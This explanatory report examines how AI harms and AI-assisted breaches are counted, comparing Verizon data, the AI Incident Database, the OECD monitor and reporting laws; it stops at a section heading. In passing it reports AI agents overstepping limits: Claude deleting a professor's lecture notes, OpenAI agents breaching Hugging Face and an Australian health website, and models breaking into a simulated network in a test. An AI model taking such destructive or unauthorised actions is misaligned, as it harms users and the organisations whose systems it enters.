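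The breach data offer a rough check on the idea that AI makes attacks more successful. The banned users sought help with phishing more than with any other way of getting in, at 44%, yet phishing's share of breaches stayed at 16%. Verizon suggests that AI may not be making phishing more successful against organisations, although it could be helping with fraud against individuals, which the study excludes. But the flat share is only weak evidence against an effect, because it would also have stayed flat if successful attacks of every kind had doubled.

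Verizon also warned that its assessment "might be obsolete" by publication. The breach data end in October 2025, and in April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Shepardson noted that Verizon was among the organisations with early access to the model for defensive work. If Verizon keeps to its usual calendar, its next edition will be the first to include breaches from after that announcement. The "operational" finding therefore describes 2025 and early 2026, and is a poor basis for planning defences in 2027.

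### Shadow AI and policy violations

The press release changed the meaning of a second AI figure. Verizon found that 45% of employees regularly used AI on company devices, up from 15% a year earlier. It counted anyone who opened an AI platform at least once every 15 days, including platforms the employer had approved. But the summary at the top of the release described the 45% as employee use of unapproved "shadow AI", and Hackread repeated this description.

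A separate finding is closer to shadow AI. Of the people who used AI on company devices, 67% did so through accounts that did not belong to the company, down from 72%. If these percentages also hold for regular users, we can estimate how many employees regularly used AI through such accounts:

- Previous edition: 0.15 × 0.72 = 11% of employees
- 2026 edition: 0.45 × 0.67 = 30% of employees

So the release may be right that shadow AI nearly tripled, even though it cited the wrong number. The estimate is rough because some employers may allow personal accounts, and a company account doesn't guarantee that the employer approved every use.

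Verizon's other evidence comes from data loss prevention software, which monitors company devices for sensitive material leaving the company. Shadow AI was the third most common non-malicious insider action in these records, and its share had quadrupled in a year. Employees most often submitted source code, followed by images and structured data. In 3.2% of the events, they uploaded research or technical documents.

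These events are policy violations, and Verizon keeps them apart from its breach data. An alert shows that an employee tried to send something to an unapproved tool. The software may have blocked the upload, or the file may have contained nothing confidential. Even if a confidential file reached the AI provider, it may have sat unread on a server. VERIS counts a loss of confidentiality only when an unauthorised party has observed or received the data, and has a separate label for data that are only at risk.

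The distinction greatly affects any total. Verizon's analysis of what employees sent to AI tools covers 858,440 events, about 38 times the number of breaches in the whole study. If each event counted as a breach, shadow AI would make up 97% of the combined total, and ransomware would make up very little of it.

Still, some of these events probably deserve to count. VERIS lists policy violations and the use of unapproved tools under misuse, so an investigator can already record them as actions. Verizon also counts it as a breach when an employee emails company data to a personal account to work from home. Such "convenience" cases made up 60% of its misuse breaches. Pasting a customer list into a personal chatbot account seems to deserve the same treatment as sending it to a personal email account, since both put the data on an outside company's servers. Verizon does not explain how it would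 decide which of these cases count.

### What an AI share would require

To publish the share of breaches that involved AI, Verizon would need a field for AI in every breach record. The field would have to show whether AI was the attacker's tool, the target or the source of the harm, and at which stage it mattered. A yes-or-no field would group a criminal who used a chatbot to fix an email's grammar with one who had an AI agent run most of the intrusion. If AI was the attacker's tool, it would also help to know whether the attacker could have done the same thing as quickly without it.

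Proposals for recording AI incidents don't necessarily cover attacks that use AI against ordinary systems. Bieringer, Paeth and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, argue that conventional security schemes omit details investigators need about AI, such as the affected model and its existing protections, and propose a new scheme based on expert interviews. But they define an AI security incident as one that affects the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an AI system, so their scheme would improve records of attacks on AI but leave out an AI-written exploit against an ordinary server. Their definition also includes potential compromises, so totals based on it would not be comparable with Verizon's counts of confirmed breaches.

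The record would also need to state the evidence that AI was used. An investigator who recovers the attacker's instructions to an AI from a server knows more than one who thinks an email reads like a chatbot's work. The evidence is often split between the AI developer, who can see what a user asked for but may not know whom they attacked, and the victim, who knows about the attack but not how the attacker prepared it. Somebody would have to match the two sets of records, but Verizon removes the victims' identities from its own.

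Most records would probably say "unknown", and the treatment of those cases could determine the result. Verizon normally leaves unknowns out of the sample when it calculates a percentage. Suppose that investigators of 20,000 breaches found AI in 400, ruled it out in 600 and could not tell in the other 19,000:

- Leaving out the unknowns: 400 ÷ 1,000 = 40%
- Treating every unknown as a no: 400 ÷ 20,000 = 2%
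- Treating every unknown as a yes: 19,400 ÷ 20,000 = 97%

The 40% would be the natural headline, but it would be reliable only if the 1,000 resolved cases resembled the rest. They probably wouldn't, because investigators are more likely to find proof of AI than proof of its absence. A careful report would print the number of unknowns next to the percentage and warn readers that, in the first few years of data, the AI share would rise simply because more investigators had started filling in the field.

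## The AI Incident Database

The AI Incident Database (AIID) covers harm of any kind involving AI, whereas IBM and Verizon start with breaches and then look for AI. It therefore includes invented legal precedents and car crashes, which no breach survey would include. Its editors rely mainly on press reports. Stanford University's AI Index charts the database's yearly totals, and readers often take the chart as evidence that AI is doing more harm.

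### From news story to incident

Anyone can submit a report to the AIID. Most reports are news articles, but people also send court filings, academic papers and social media posts. Mengesha and colleagues counted 5,866 submissions by spring 2026, 84% of them from 123 named contributors. Most contributors submit articles they happen to read rather than searching systematically, so the reading habits of about a hundred people affect which incidents are counted.

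An editor decides whether each report describes a qualifying event and whether the database already has it. Reports are the evidence for an incident, which is the editors' own short account of what happened, with a number, a title and a date. Editors add later reports about the same event to the existing incident, including reports of lawsuits, recalls and fines. If one article reports that a robotaxi blocked an ambulance and another reports a regulator's investigation months later, the database has one incident with two reports.

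Under Atherton and McGregor's current guide for editors, an incident needs an allegation that an AI system was "implicated" in an event that harmed, or nearly harmed, people, property or the environment. An allegation is enough because editors don't rule on whether it is true. They ask whether there was a specific event, whether an AI system is identifiable, whether it helped cause the event (the but-for test), whether there was harm or a credible near miss, and whether at least one source supports the essentials.

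The harm can be small, but it has to go beyond annoyance. An invented citation in a lawyer's private draft normally doesn't count, though it does once the lawyer files it in court. A chatbot outage that affects thousands of people doesn't count either, unless it causes something worse, such as an interruption to emergency care.

Reports that fail these tests can still enter the database in another form. McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022), in *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*, added two categories after a backlog of such reports had built up:

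- **Incident:** The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell filed an emergency bankruptcy motion that contained AI-generated legal errors.
- **Issue:** Researchers showed that slight changes to a street sign can fool machine-learning software, but nobody had yet exploited the weakness. An issue is roughly what the OECD calls a hazard.
- **Variant:** Google Translate gives a second user the same kind of gender-biased translation that an existing incident describes, with similar harm. A variant needs the same system, similar causes and similar harm.

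McGregor and colleagues wanted a variant category because they expected generative models to produce more incidents than editors could log one by one. When an editor records a repeat as a variant, it does not add to the incident total. Atherton and McGregor still let editors create a new incident if combining the events would hide distinct people, places or official responses. Two careful editors could therefore reach different totals from the same articles.

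### Sorting incidents by harm and by cause

Outside researchers have built classification schemes, or taxonomies, on top of the entries. The two that the AIID has supported longest ask different questions.

Annotators at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, classify harm by asking whether there was harm, whether an AI system was involved, and whether the two are directly linked. CSET's *Adding Structure to AI Harm* (2023) separates tangible harm, such as injury or financial loss, from intangible harm, such as bias or privacy violations, which cannot be observed directly. According to the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1_Annotator-1* page, two annotators classify each incident independently, and colleagues then review their work.

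The Goals, Methods and Failures (GMF) taxonomy classifies the causes of incidents. Annotators record what the system was for, what technology it used and what went wrong technically. They mark each answer as known or potential and keep the passage of text that supports it.

An early AIID entry shows how differently the two work. In 2018 a robot in an Amazon warehouse in New Jersey punctured a can of bear repellent. Twenty-four workers went to hospital, one of them in critical condition. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, quote the coverage, and from those facts an annotator could fill in the two taxonomies like this:

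| Taxonomy | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| CSET | Was there harm? | Yes, tangible harm to health |
| CSET | Was an AI system involved? | Unclear, since a robot need not use AI |
| CSET | Is there a direct link? | Yes, officials said that a robot caused the accident |
| GMF | What was the system for? | Probably moving goods |
| GMF | How did it work? | Unknown, potentially with computer vision |
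| GMF | What technically failed? | Unknown, potentially detection of the can |

The harm is easy to classify because reporters can count the people in hospital, but almost nothing is known about the cause because they rarely learn how the machine worked. A robot arm on a fixed path could have punctured the same can, so the case might fail the substitution test and be an ordinary industrial accident.

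Misuse is hard to classify with the GMF taxonomy. If a fraudster uses a deepfake to steal money, CSET's annotators can record a financial loss, but GMF annotators have no technical failure to record because the deepfake tool worked as intended. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) suggests not applying the GMF taxonomy to such cases. That is reasonable, but a chart of causes based on the taxonomy would then leave out most deepfake fraud.

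Both taxonomies also cover only part of the collection. When Paeth and colleagues wrote, the AIID had more than 750 incidents, of which 214 had CSET harm classifications and 188 had GMF ones. A chart of AIID incidents by harm or cause may therefore leave many out, so it is worth checking how many it includes.

### Uncertain facts and dates

Paeth and colleagues reviewed the incidents that had given editors the most trouble. Many lacked basic facts, such as which model was involved or how many people it harmed. Developers know more than journalists, but Paeth and colleagues doubt that mandatory reporting would fully solve the problem, because logs can be incomplete and customers can alter a system after they buy it. Applying the but-for test also requires knowing what would have happened without the AI, which nobody can observe.

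It is also sometimes unclear whether an incident caused harm. The AI Incident Database's page for CSET's first taxonomy lists 41 incidents as having caused harm, 15 as near misses and 44 as unclear.

Some incidents are also hard to date. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the authorities wrongly accused families of tax fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. It is unclear when the algorithm came into use, and hard to say when the harm ended, since many children went into foster care. The AIID records all of this as one incident with one date, so an annual chart puts years of harm into a single year.

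Atherton and McGregor tell editors to use the date of the event if they can find it, then the date of the first harm, and the date of a lawsuit or news article only if necessary. Allmendinger and colleagues found a start date for only 1,036 of the 1,901 incidents they studied from the AIID and two other collections. For the other 865, they had to use the date a database listed for the incident, which may be later than the harm.

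### One campaign or hundreds of incidents

When one cause harms many people, editors have to decide how many incidents to record. The AIID has an entry for a US investigation of Tesla's Autopilot that followed more than a dozen fatal accidents. Paeth and colleagues explain that reports on such crashes often lack the technical details editors need to tell the crashes apart.

Deepfake campaigns are even harder to count. Under Atherton and McGregor's rule, a coordinated campaign can be one incident if the same people ran it with the same tools and aims. Editors can add separate incidents for parts of the campaign that have, for example, their own victim and date, but should not add one for every post or image. The AIID has broad entries on Russian disinformation and one for a single deepfake of Olena Zelenska, Ukraine's first lady. A reader who adds these up may count some of the same activity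 twice.

The choice can change a whole year's total. The AI Index gives 233 incidents for 2024 and 362 for 2025. Suppose that one of the 362 was a campaign of 300 deepfake videos, each aimed at a different person:

- Counted as one incident: 362 in 2025, up 55% on 2024
- Counted as 300 incidents: 361 + 300 = 661 in 2025, up 184% on 2024

*What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, 2026) cites an estimate that xAI's chatbot Grok was at one point producing 6,700 sexualized images an hour. If each image counted as an incident, one hour of Grok's output would contain more than four times as many incidents as the 1,460 that the AIID held in spring 2026.

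The editors are right not to count each image as a separate incident, because Grok images would then dominate the database. But their totals give the same weight to a mass of abusive images as to a lawyer's false citation. In their study of chatbots and self-harm, Mengesha and colleagues estimated that the 12 matching entries for 2025 represented between 10,014 and 110,025 individual harms. Nearly all of these came from two entries that summarised wide patterns.

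### Does the chart show that AI harm is rising?

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts 362 incidents for 2025 and reports that the yearly number stayed under 100 until 2022. The previous edition, *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025), counted 233 for 2024, a 56.4% increase that implies about 149 for 2023. The recorded number grew by a little over half in both 2024 and 2025.

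These figures are not final, because editors keep adding older events. McGregor and colleagues reported that the database more than doubled during 2022, to slightly over 400 incidents. Editors must have added more than 200 incidents that year, far more than the AI Index dates to 2022, which means many of them happened earlier. The count for 2025 will probably grow too, and the true rise may be steeper than the chart now shows.

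**Media coverage.** Atherton told Booth that the rise partly reflects closer media scrutiny of AI. But *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insuring AI, notes that journalists may lose interest in individual incidents as AI becomes routine, and suggests that this growing underreporting probably outweighs the extra attention. If so, harm has risen faster than the chart shows. The AIID can't show which effect is larger, because it has no record of the events that journalists ignored.

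Wider use probably accounts for part of the rise, as it did in Mengesha and colleagues' estimates for chatbots and self-harm, but the extra harm is still real.

The best evidence that misuse of generative AI has increased comes from the MIT AI Incident Tracker, which uses a language model to sort the AIID's entries by type of harm, cause and severity. According to Booth, incidents in which malicious actors used AI have risen eightfold since 2022, while reports of AI-generated misinformation and discrimination fell in 2025. Since 2023, deepfake videos have accounted for more incidents than autonomous vehicles, facial recognition and content moderation combined.

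Systems that generate video, voice or images now account for around half of reported incidents, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative. If that holds for 2025, all other kinds of AI together account for about 180 incidents, well above the yearly totals before 2022. Deepfakes therefore explain much of the rise but probably not all of it.

The mix of incidents in the database has also changed. The page for CSET's first taxonomy lists 72 incidents as accidents, four as deliberate or expected, and 24 as unclear. But the share of intentional incidents has grown every year since 2021, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker*. A long-run chart of AIID incidents therefore begins with mostly model failures and ends with a large share of fraud. Few of the new cases are cyberattacks, though. The MIT AI Risk Initiative describes most recent incidents with malicious actors as frauds,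 scams or targeted attacks, so the trend is weak evidence about the breaches that IBM and Verizon study.

These categories are reasonably good for showing broad trends but too unreliable for fine distinctions. In a pilot for the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two experts classified the same ten incidents. Their agreement on the severity of harm was only 0.31, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Several language models met the low standard of matching the experts' agreed answers at least as well as the experts had matched each other.

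The AI Incident Database (AIID) has always had what it calls "adaptive criteria", a set of rules that grows as editors meet new cases. The current guide dates from October 2026, too late to have directly affected the AI Index figures, although it partly records what editors were already doing.

Applying the guide's rules would change at least one trend. The 12 AIID entries on chatbots and self-harm in 2025 consisted of six individual cases, three reports of safety tests and three summaries of wider patterns. The guide normally excludes tests that harm nobody and general claims without an identifiable event. If only the individual cases are kept, the count triples from two in 2024 to six in 2025, instead of rising sixfold.

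This is one small sample, so it does not show that half of all AIID entries would disappear. A better test would have the same editors apply the current rules to a random sample of entries from every year. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) recommends regular audits of this kind, after finding that three of the incidents it cites may not qualify as AI incidents under some definitions.

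The chart is good evidence that people are documenting many more cases of AI harm, especially deepfake fraud. Actual cases have probably increased too, because AI use has grown and deepfakes have become better and easier to make. The chart doesn't show that AI does more harm per use, and its 55% rise in 2025 doesn't measure how much harm increased.

### Why other collections have different totals

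The AIAAIC Repository (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) has a wider scope than the AIID. *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025) describes it as emphasising broad effects such as job losses, environmental damage and misleading marketing. In September 2024 it held 1,009 incidents and 411 issues, while the AIID had a little over 750 incidents. Counting both incidents and issues would make the AIAAIC total nearly twice the AIID's.

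The difference in scope is clear in the MIT tracker's results, which show no more than three socioeconomic or environmental incidents in the AIID in any year. Job losses spread across an industry rarely amount to the specific event that AIID editors require, so someone who relied on the AIID alone could conclude that AI hardly affects employment.

The MIT tracker draws its incidents from the AIID. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* describes a classification of 1,600 AIID incidents, so adding the tracker's total to the AIID's would count the same events twice.

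Even a careful merger of databases requires judgement about which records are duplicates. Allmendinger and colleagues combined the AIID and AIAAIC and counted 2,872 incidents since 2016. They instructed the language model that grouped the records to keep them separate in doubtful cases, because they considered a missed duplicate less harmful than deleting a real incident. The true number of distinct incidents may therefore be somewhat lower.

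### The case for collecting news stories

AIID editors modelled the database on aviation, where investigators study individual crashes to prevent similar ones. One well-documented case can be useful for this even if many others like it went unreported. The editors don't claim to measure how common AI harm is.

The GMF taxonomy supports a tool that lets a team planning a new system enter the system's goal and technology and retrieve past incidents in which similar systems went wrong. For this purpose, a broad collection is better than a narrow one, and it matters little whether a campaign has one entry or ten. Atherton argues that news remains one of the best public sources for such cases, since the mandatory reporting laws cover only the most serious ones.

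Researchers can also learn from what happened after an incident. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) compares similar AIID incidents that did and did not lead to a response from developers, deployers or others. Sampling bias heavily affects the database's statistics, as the paper acknowledges, but comparing documented cases can still suggest why one victim got a response and another did not.

This defence is partly convincing, but selection bias affects lessons as well as rates. Mengesha and colleagues give the example of a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country that penalises people from certain postcodes. No victim can afford to sue, no journalist writes about it, and the company eventually replaces the model, so nobody learns anything from the case. A safety team that relied on the AIID would be well prepared for a chatbot whose shocking answer goes viral, but not for discrimination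 that goes unreported.

In *The First Taxonomy of AI Incidents*, McGregor (2021) explains that people at member organisations of the Partnership on AI, the database's first host, reported much of the original data. He considers this a major reason that Google, Facebook and Amazon ranked so high among the companies that appear most often. The ranking therefore partly reflects who volunteered reports, which matters to a buyer using it to choose a safe supplier.

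Atherton and McGregor therefore warn researchers not to present incident counts as comparative safety rates without a defensible denominator. Aviation has such a denominator in the number of miles passengers fly. The AIID's criteria page credits decades of safety improvements with an 81-fold fall in aviation deaths since 1970, a figure that depends on knowing that mileage.

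## The OECD's definitions and its incident monitor

In spring 2026 the OECD's monitor held 9,218 incidents, according to Mengesha and colleagues, more than six times as many as the AIID. The OECD defines an incident more broadly and uses software instead of editors to select stories. The software sometimes records one event several times or accepts stories that don't fit the definition.

### The 2024 definitions

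Under Perset and Aranda's full definition, an event is an incident if an AI system's development, use or malfunction "directly or indirectly leads to" harm. They also define a serious AI incident, which causes worse harm, such as a death, and a serious AI hazard, which could plausibly cause harm that bad. Every serious incident is also an incident, so adding the two totals would count serious incidents twice.

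The harm has to belong to at least one of four classes:

| Class of harm | Less obvious cases it includes |
|---|---|
| (a) Injury or harm to people's health | Psychological harm |
| (b) Disruption of critical infrastructure | Disruption of financial or electoral systems, in some countries |
| (c) Violations of human rights, or of laws protecting fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights | Damage to a person's reputation, hate speech, disinformation |
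| (d) Harm to property, communities or the environment | Financial loss, damage to an organisation's reputation |

These classes cover almost anything that a newspaper would call harm. Class (c) is the strictest because it requires someone to have violated a right or broken a law, but the monitor doesn't always apply this limit. In November 2026 the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* counted the airline Qantas's plan to cut 850 jobs as an incident, and its AI-generated explanation described the job losses as a violation of labour rights. If the job cuts were lawful, the plan would belong in the count only under class (d), as harm to a community.

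The threshold for a serious incident is hard to apply. Disruption of infrastructure counts only if it is "serious and irreversible", a phrase that also appears in the EU's AI Act. If an AI fault cut off a city's electricity for two days before engineers restored it, the disruption itself would apparently not qualify, though a death during the blackout would. Perset and Aranda leave each country to decide what "serious" means.

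### Which events each clause covers

The definition covers all four kinds of event, though some only through its loosest wording. Each of these examples was in the monitor in November 2026:

| Kind of event | Clause that covers it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Model failure | "Malfunction", or "use" if the system worked as designed | Anthropic's Claude deleted a law professor's lecture notes during a routine edit |
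| Misuse | "Use" | A fraudster used ChatGPT to forge documents for a fake £154 million takeover bid |
| Conventional cyberattack | "Use" if the attacker used AI, otherwise only "indirectly" | A flaw in third-party software exposed data from more than 100 Korean corporate Claude accounts |
| Product defect | "Malfunction" if the fault is in the AI system, otherwise only "indirectly" | Technical failures in the EU's new border system caused long airport queues |

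If "use" did not include deliberate misuse, the definition would exclude most deepfake fraud, because the tools work as intended. But including misuse means that one total combines crimes with engineering faults, so readers can't tell from a rise in the total whether AI systems have become less reliable.

"Development" covers harm that happens before anyone uses the system. Perset and Aranda give the example of a company that infringes copyright by training a model on proprietary material. The monitor applies the clause much more broadly. A December 2026 entry counts the loss of American farmland to AI data centres as an incident, on the grounds that the centres' "development and use" caused it. A data centre for video streaming could have taken the same land, so this entry fails the substitution test. But if demand for AI is why so many data centres are being built, AI did indirectly lead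 to the harm.

The word "indirectly" is the biggest difference from the AIID, whose editors require the AI system to have had an important role. Perset and Aranda set no minimum for that role. The flaw that exposed the Claude accounts could have exposed the customers of any online service, and the intruder, an outside security firm, didn't reach anything Claude had written. The monitor still counted the intrusion because the accounts belonged to an AI service.

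Whether a product defect counts as an AI incident also depends on where the AI system ends. The OECD defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs. A battery fire in a household robot is a malfunction of the AI system if the whole robot counts as that system, but an ordinary product defect if only the software does. The entry on the EU border system attributes delays and glitches to the system's biometric recognition technology, but ordinary IT could just as well have caused them.

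### How the monitor finds events

The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes the process that has been in place since November 2024:

1. Event Registry, a news intelligence platform, processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same happening into clusters. The monitor retrieves the clusters that concern AI, about 1,000 a day.
2. A small language model filters out clusters that seem irrelevant. A larger model then reads a summary of each remaining cluster and labels it an incident, a hazard or unrelated.
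3. The models classify each article in the cluster separately. If most of the articles get a different label from the cluster, the cluster's label changes to match.
4. Another model writes a title and summary and fills in details such as the type of harm, using three articles from prominent news outlets.
5. The software finds the ten existing entries with the most similar summaries, and a model decides whether the new cluster belongs with any of them. If not, the cluster becomes a new entry.

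Each unit in the monitor's charts is a cluster of articles that software has grouped as being about one event, sometimes merged with similar clusters. Ideally, a story counts once whether it has 200 articles or one. The OECD does not check whether the articles are accurate.

The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* showed about 18,935 incidents and hazards when its newest entries were from 10 November 2026, and about 19,533 three weeks later. That is an increase of about 28 a day. The methodology page gives the daily average as "around 10" in one place and 30 in another, and only the second figure fits the recent totals.

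These totals include hazards, which made up 5,312 of the 14,530 entries (37%) that Mengesha and colleagues counted in the spring. Many hazards are warnings, forecasts or plans rather than events in the ordinary sense. Of 17 entries dated 1 December 2026, six were hazards, and all six were of this kind. In one, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner warned that advanced AI could cause a global collapse in asset prices. In another, Nvidia and SpaceX announced a data centre in orbit. None of the six was a near miss, the kind of hazard an engineer could learn the most from.

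This follows from the definitions, because Perset and Aranda count AI-related risks as hazards if those risks could lead to incidents. But it means the monitor's hazard count depends heavily on how often newspapers print warnings about AI. Anyone who wants to know how much harm AI has caused should set the monitor's filter to incidents only.

### Duplicates and wrong labels

Two entries dated 1 December 2026 show two ways clustering can fail. One describes an AI-assisted attack on Canadian government networks that compromised 125,000 documents. The other describes AI-powered attacks on Canadian government services and a British test in which OpenAI's models broke into a simulated company network. The monitor therefore appears to list the Canadian attack twice, and the second entry combines two unrelated events. The test harmed nobody and should have been classified as a hazard at most, yet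 the monitor's explanation for classifying the second entry as an incident relies mainly on the test.

Late coverage also creates duplicates. The monitor adds articles to an entry for only four days, and the OECD warns that later articles are likely to become separate events. In November 2026 the monitor added an incident about Australia's plan for an AI regulator, which the government announced after an OpenAI agent breached a health department website in June. If the monitor had already recorded the breach, the announcement added a second incident without any new harm. An AIID editor would have added the article to the existing incident.

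It is unclear how common duplicates are across the whole monitor. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) analysed 7,027 of the monitor's entries and noted only that a collection "may occasionally list the same event twice". Mengesha and colleagues' search on chatbots and self-harm suggests a much bigger problem, since the monitor's 77 matches for 2025 contained only three individual cases. Duplicates are probably more common than average on that topic, because lawsuits keep the same few deaths in the news for months.

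Mengesha and colleagues argue that even a database with some overcounting probably gives a reasonable lower bound for most kinds of harm, because so much harm goes unreported. This seems right for common harms such as deepfake fraud, but less so for rare events that the press covers heavily, such as a fatal robotaxi crash, where duplicates could outnumber the cases reporters missed.

The monitor also mislabels some incidents as hazards. According to the summary of an entry about cybercrime in the Indian city of Hyderabad, hackers' use of AI agents had resulted in significant financial fraud. The monitor nevertheless labelled the entry a hazard, on the grounds that no harm had happened yet.

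### Published accuracy figures

The OECD's accounts of its methods give accuracy figures only for the older system that it replaced in November 2024. The OECD's *Event Registry data* reports that 89% of the examples this system flagged as AI incidents were real incidents (its precision), and that it found 90% of the real incidents (its recall). Its score for identifying the type of harm was much lower, at 57%.

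The 89% probably overstates how well the system worked on real news. The validation set contained 245 incidents and only 94 other examples, whereas most AI news stories are not about incidents. Suppose that the system saw 1,000 stories, of which 30 were real incidents, and wrongly flagged 3% of the rest:

- On the validation set: 221 right, 27 wrong = 89% precision
- On the 1,000 stories: 27 right, 29 wrong = 48% precision

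The 3% false-positive rate is an assumption. The system wrongly flagged about 29% of the non-incidents in the validation set, but Event Registry had chosen those to resemble incidents, so the rate for ordinary news should be much lower. Precision still depends heavily on this rate when real incidents are rare.

The older system also used a different definition, which covered "unexpected or unintended" events, including those in which an AI system merely performed worse than expected. It also counted very simple statistical credit scoring as AI. The OECD is reclassifying the older entries with the current method. Until it finishes, any chart that includes data from before and after November 2024 combines incidents counted under two definitions.

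The methodology page gives no precision or recall figures for the current method, and it seems to be out of date. It lists three possible labels (incident, hazard and unrelated), but explanations in recent entries also mention "Complementary Information" and "Beneficial Use". The models the page names, such as GPT-4o, are well behind the best models of late 2026. The OECD could settle much of the uncertainty by having two people independently check a few hundred random entries for duplicates and wrong labels, and publishing the results.

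The OECD's *AI Incidents* describes the monitor as a "reality check" on whether the definitions work in practice, not as the final product. The monitor is useful for this, because the job cuts, data centres and market forecasts among its entries suggest that "indirectly leads to" and "could plausibly lead to" are too loose for software to apply without a required minimum level of AI involvement.

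### Incidents as a share of AI news

The monitor's front page says that incidents seem to be getting more attention but have "actually gone down as a share of all AI news". In a January conference talk, the OECD (2026) reported that the number of incidents was rising while their share of AI-related news events remained stable.

This is better than a raw count because it allows for the general growth in AI news. But the denominator measures how much AI is reported on rather than how much it is used. If technology companies announced twice as many products next year and harm stayed the same, the share would fall although AI had become no safer. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) has a similar limitation. It sorts the monitor's reports into 14 themes and finds that some account for a growing share of coverage and others for a shrinking one. A theme's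 share can fall simply because another theme received more coverage.

### The common reporting framework

News reports often omit facts that a safety team needs, so the OECD has also designed a form for people to report incidents directly. Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025), in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, collected 88 possible criteria from four existing schemes, including the AIID and a portal for product recalls, and reduced them to 29. Seven are mandatory:

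- title
- description
- how the AI system relates to the incident
- information about the person submitting the report
- supporting material
- severity
- type of harm

The third records the AI system's causal role, and the person submitting the report can choose several answers. Three describe direct involvement: the system was the main cause, it contributed, or it failed to act when it should have. Three describe indirect involvement: overreliance or intentional misuse, human error, and failure to comply with the law. The person can also write in other answers.

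These answers would not cleanly separate the four kinds of event. One answer covers both a doctor who trusts a wrong diagnosis and a government that deliberately uses facial recognition to spy on people, although the first involves a model failure and the second is misuse. No answer is specific to attacks on AI systems or to cases in which AI was merely present. Someone reporting the exposed Claude accounts would probably have to choose "other".

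Optional fields could fill some of these gaps. One records whether anybody used the system in an unintended or wrongful way. This comes closest to recording intent, but it could apply to both careless and criminal use. Other fields record whether the incident was linked to the training data, the model or an interaction between several AI systems.

The date, the country, the name of the system and the organisation behind it are also optional, so two people could submit valid reports of the same crash that nobody could reliably match. Perset and colleagues kept the mandatory list short to make reporting easier, which is reasonable for a form anyone can fill in, since a victim may not know which model a company used. The OECD could make these fields mandatory and still keep reporting easy by accepting "unknown" as an answer.

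### Comparability against national freedom

The OECD states two aims for its definitions: to make countries' systems work together, and to let each country choose which incidents and hazards to cover. These aims conflict whenever somebody compares national totals. Suppose that two countries each have 100 incidents, of which 10 cause a death, 30 put somebody in hospital and 60 cause minor losses:

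- Country A treats any hospital stay as serious: 40 serious incidents
- Country B treats only deaths as serious: 10 serious incidents

Country A would look four times as dangerous. The framework's severity field relies on the same labels, so it would not help. A reader could apply one threshold to both countries using the number of deaths and injuries, but the field for that number is optional.

In 2026, OpenAI agents breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The research organisation GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* notes that California officials said the breach did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, while OpenAI did notify EU authorities. A count based on mandatory reports in California would therefore miss an event that EU authorities knew about.

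Perset and colleagues think such differences have some value because they show how countries perceive incidents. Countries also have good reasons to set their own thresholds. A small regulator, for example, may have time to investigate only deaths. The OECD could allow different thresholds and still keep the data comparable if every country recorded the same basic facts before applying its own threshold, but the current framework makes too many of those facts optional.

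### Adoption and changes

The OECD's Digital Policy Committee approved the definitions in March 2024, and the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental group, approved the reporting framework that December. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's International Telecommunication Union, calls the framework a step towards standardised reporting.

Such support doesn't mean that countries count incidents in the same way. The EU's legal wording closely resembles the OECD's, at least in part because Perset and Aranda drew on the draft EU law for their definitions. The AIID and the draft international standard still use their own definitions. Mengesha and colleagues found that there was still no agreement in 2026 on how to analyse incident data or compare it over time.

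The OECD did not change the definitions in 2026, and its methodology page still gave the 2024 wording in December. The page also described the process for accepting reports from the public as under development, 21 months after the OECD published the framework.

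## Incident reporting laws in the EU, California and New York

The EU's AI Act, California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) and New York's RAISE Act require companies to report some AI incidents to regulators. These reports can cover incidents that journalists never hear about, which databases built from news stories miss. But each law sets a high threshold for reporting, and by early December 2026 none of the three jurisdictions seems to have published how many reports it had received.

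### The EU's definition of a serious incident

The AI Act's main reporting duty concerns "high-risk" AI systems, such as those for hiring, credit scoring or medical devices. Under Article 3(49) of the Act, an incident is serious if an AI system malfunctions, or something else goes wrong with it, and this directly or indirectly causes at least one of four harms:

- (a) a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health
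- (b) serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- (c) a breach of EU-law obligations that protect fundamental rights
- (d) serious harm to property or the environment

The list closely resembles the OECD's, but the OECD also counts harm from the ordinary use of an AI system. The EU definition requires an incident or a malfunction, and the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (September 2025) describes an incident as an unplanned deviation in performance. Most deepfake fraud would therefore fall outside the EU definition.

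The EU AI Act's *Article 73* puts the duty to report on the provider, meaning the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name. The provider reports to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces product rules, in the country where the incident happened. It must do so as soon as it establishes a causal link, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The outer limits run from the moment the provider or, in some cases, the organisation using the system becomes aware of the incident:

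- Disruption of critical infrastructure, or a "widespread infringement" that harms people's collective interests in several EU countries: two days
- A death: 10 days
- Any other serious incident: 15 days

A provider that doesn't yet have all the facts can send an incomplete report first. National authorities must immediately report every serious incident to the Commission, so it could produce an EU-wide count.

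### How the Commission reads "indirectly"

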